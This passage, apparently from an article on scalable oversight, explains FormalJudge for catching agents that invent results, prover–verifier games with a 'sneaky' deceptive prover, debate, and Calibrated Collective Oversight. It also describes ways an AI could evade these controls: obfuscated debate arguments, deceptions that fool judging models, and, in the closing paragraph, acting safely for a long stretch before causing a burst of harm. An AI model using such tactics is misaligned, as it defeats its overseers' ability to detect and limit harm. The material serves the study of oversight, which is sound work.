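- if there is a flight, check-in date ≥ arrival date: 15 March ≥ 16 March, which is false

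The verdict is "unsafe" because one condition fails. A language model judging the whole log might easily overlook the one-day difference.

The example also contains a translation mistake. The user wants the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival, but the second condition accepts any later day too. A booking from 18 March would pass, and the solver's proof would be correct even though the rule it checked was wrong.

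Zhou and colleagues tested whether this method lets a small judge oversee a large agent. They paired Qwen-2.5 judges and agents of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters in all 16 combinations. For each size of agent, the judges assessed 200 records in which the agent deceived the user, for example by inventing results, and 200 in which it did not. Ordinary language-model judges were 78% to 85% accurate on the smallest agent and 62% to 71% accurate on the largest. FormalJudge's accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and with it the 7-billion-parameter judge exceeded 90% on the 72-billion-parameter agent.

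In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 judged seven different agents. The table shows its average accuracy across them.

| Test | Direct verdict | Verdict with Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 65% | 75% | 94% |
| Unsafe use of tools | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Following a customer's requirements | 66% | 70% | 75% |

The improvement was much larger for deception than for the other two tests. This kind of deception may suit the method especially well, because a claim to have created a file or found a result can be checked with an obvious yes-or-no question about the log.

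For a single log, the advantage over Python probably comes more from asking the model narrow questions with less text to read than from formal proof, the explanation Zhou and colleagues give. Once the facts are fixed, a line of Python can compare 750 with 800 as reliably as a solver can.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which judged each record three times and took a majority vote. A deception that fooled the panel would count as honest behaviour, so the results can't show whether FormalJudge catches deception that strong models miss.

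The weak model still has to choose the right questions and answer them correctly. Zhou and colleagues report that most of the remaining errors come from these two steps. If a verdict depends on ten facts and the model gets each right 98% of the time, it gets all ten right only 82% of the time. The method also helps little with rules that nobody can turn into factual questions, such as a ban on subtle manipulation.

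### Training strong models to be checkable

A developer can also train the strong model to produce work that a weak evaluator can check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a prover–verifier game on school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model played both a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct. After each round, the verifier trained on the new solutions, including the wrong ones it had rated as correct.

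The sneaky prover is meant to counter overoptimisation. A prover trained against a fixed verifier will eventually find the verifier's mistakes, but in this game the verifier keeps learning from them. During training, people with little time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The game therefore makes honest work clearer but also trains a model to deceive people.

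The verifier learned from problems with known answers, so the method can help with questions that nobody can answer independently only if the verifier's skill carries over to them. That is a bigger assumption for judgements about harm than for arithmetic, because people often disagree about the right verdict.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) groups prover–verifier games with debate, in which two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Debate can reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,000 steps. They compare their results at the halfway point. If these match, the disagreement lies in the second half, and if not, in the first. After ten rounds of halving, the judge has only one disputed step to check.

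This works only if the honest debater can find the error. A dishonest debater might build an argument with so many plausible steps that its opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't locate the flaw. If the argument had 1,000 steps and one error, a judge who checked one step at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Later theory has focused on this problem. Overman and Bayati cite 2024 work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on debates that remain efficient for both the debaters and the judge, and 2025 work by the same group on when a debate remains reliable despite such arguments.

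In a debate, the weak judge has to evaluate the disputed step correctly and resist persuasion about everything else. Language-model judges have had mixed results. In the study by Engels and colleagues, for example, a judge with much lower general ability than the debaters did barely better than guessing.

### Adjusting caution after mistakes

Overman and Bayati's own method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, doesn't require any evaluator to decide whether an action is harmful before the agent takes it. The strong agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. The list always includes a cautious default, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Several weak overseers then score every action, and the method adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the default:

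Δ(a) = the sum of |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)| over all overseers i,

where qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score for action a, and a₀ is the default. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λΔ(a),

where U(a) is the action's usefulness and λ sets the level of caution. The table gives a made-up example for a coding agent.

| Action | Usefulness | Difference from default | Value if λ = 0 | Value if λ = 1 | Value if λ = 3 |
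|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the login system | 9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | −15 |
| Change one line | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ask a person | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent rewrites the login system when λ is below 0.5, changes one line when it is between 0.5 and 2.5, and asks a person when it is higher.

After each action, somebody or something reports the harm done, ℓ, from 0 to 1, and λ changes by

η(ℓ − α),

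where α is the average rate of harm that the developer will tolerate and η controls the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.1, one full harm raises λ by 0.095 and one safe action lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 safe actions to cancel one harm, which corresponds to a rate of 1 in 20.

Adding up all the changes over T actions gives

average harm = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (ηT).

If asking a person is always harmless and the agent always faces the choice in the table, λ can't rise much above 2.5, because no further harm occurs once the agent starts asking. Starting from λ = 0, average harm is then at most 7.6% after 1,000 actions and 5.3% after 10,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

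Overman and Bayati tested the method on coding tasks and text-based games. In the coding tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent with deliberately harmful aims. In the games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's rewards. The rate of violations was close to the chosen target in both settings.

At least one overseer has to score a harmful action differently from the default, but the overseers don't have to understand the agent's plan or agree on what it should do. If every overseer scores the action and the default the same, Δ is 0 and no value of λ can stop the action. The default must also be safe. Finally, somebody has to notice harm after it happens, because otherwise λ falls as though the action had been safe.

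The guarantee covers only average harm, so an agent could exploit it by acting safely for a long time and then causing harm. In the coding example, 500 safe actions would lower λ from 2.5 to 0. The agent could then make six harmful rewrites in a row before λ passed 0.5. Its average harm over the 506 actions would be 1.2%, within the 5% target, even if one of the six rewrites were irreversible.
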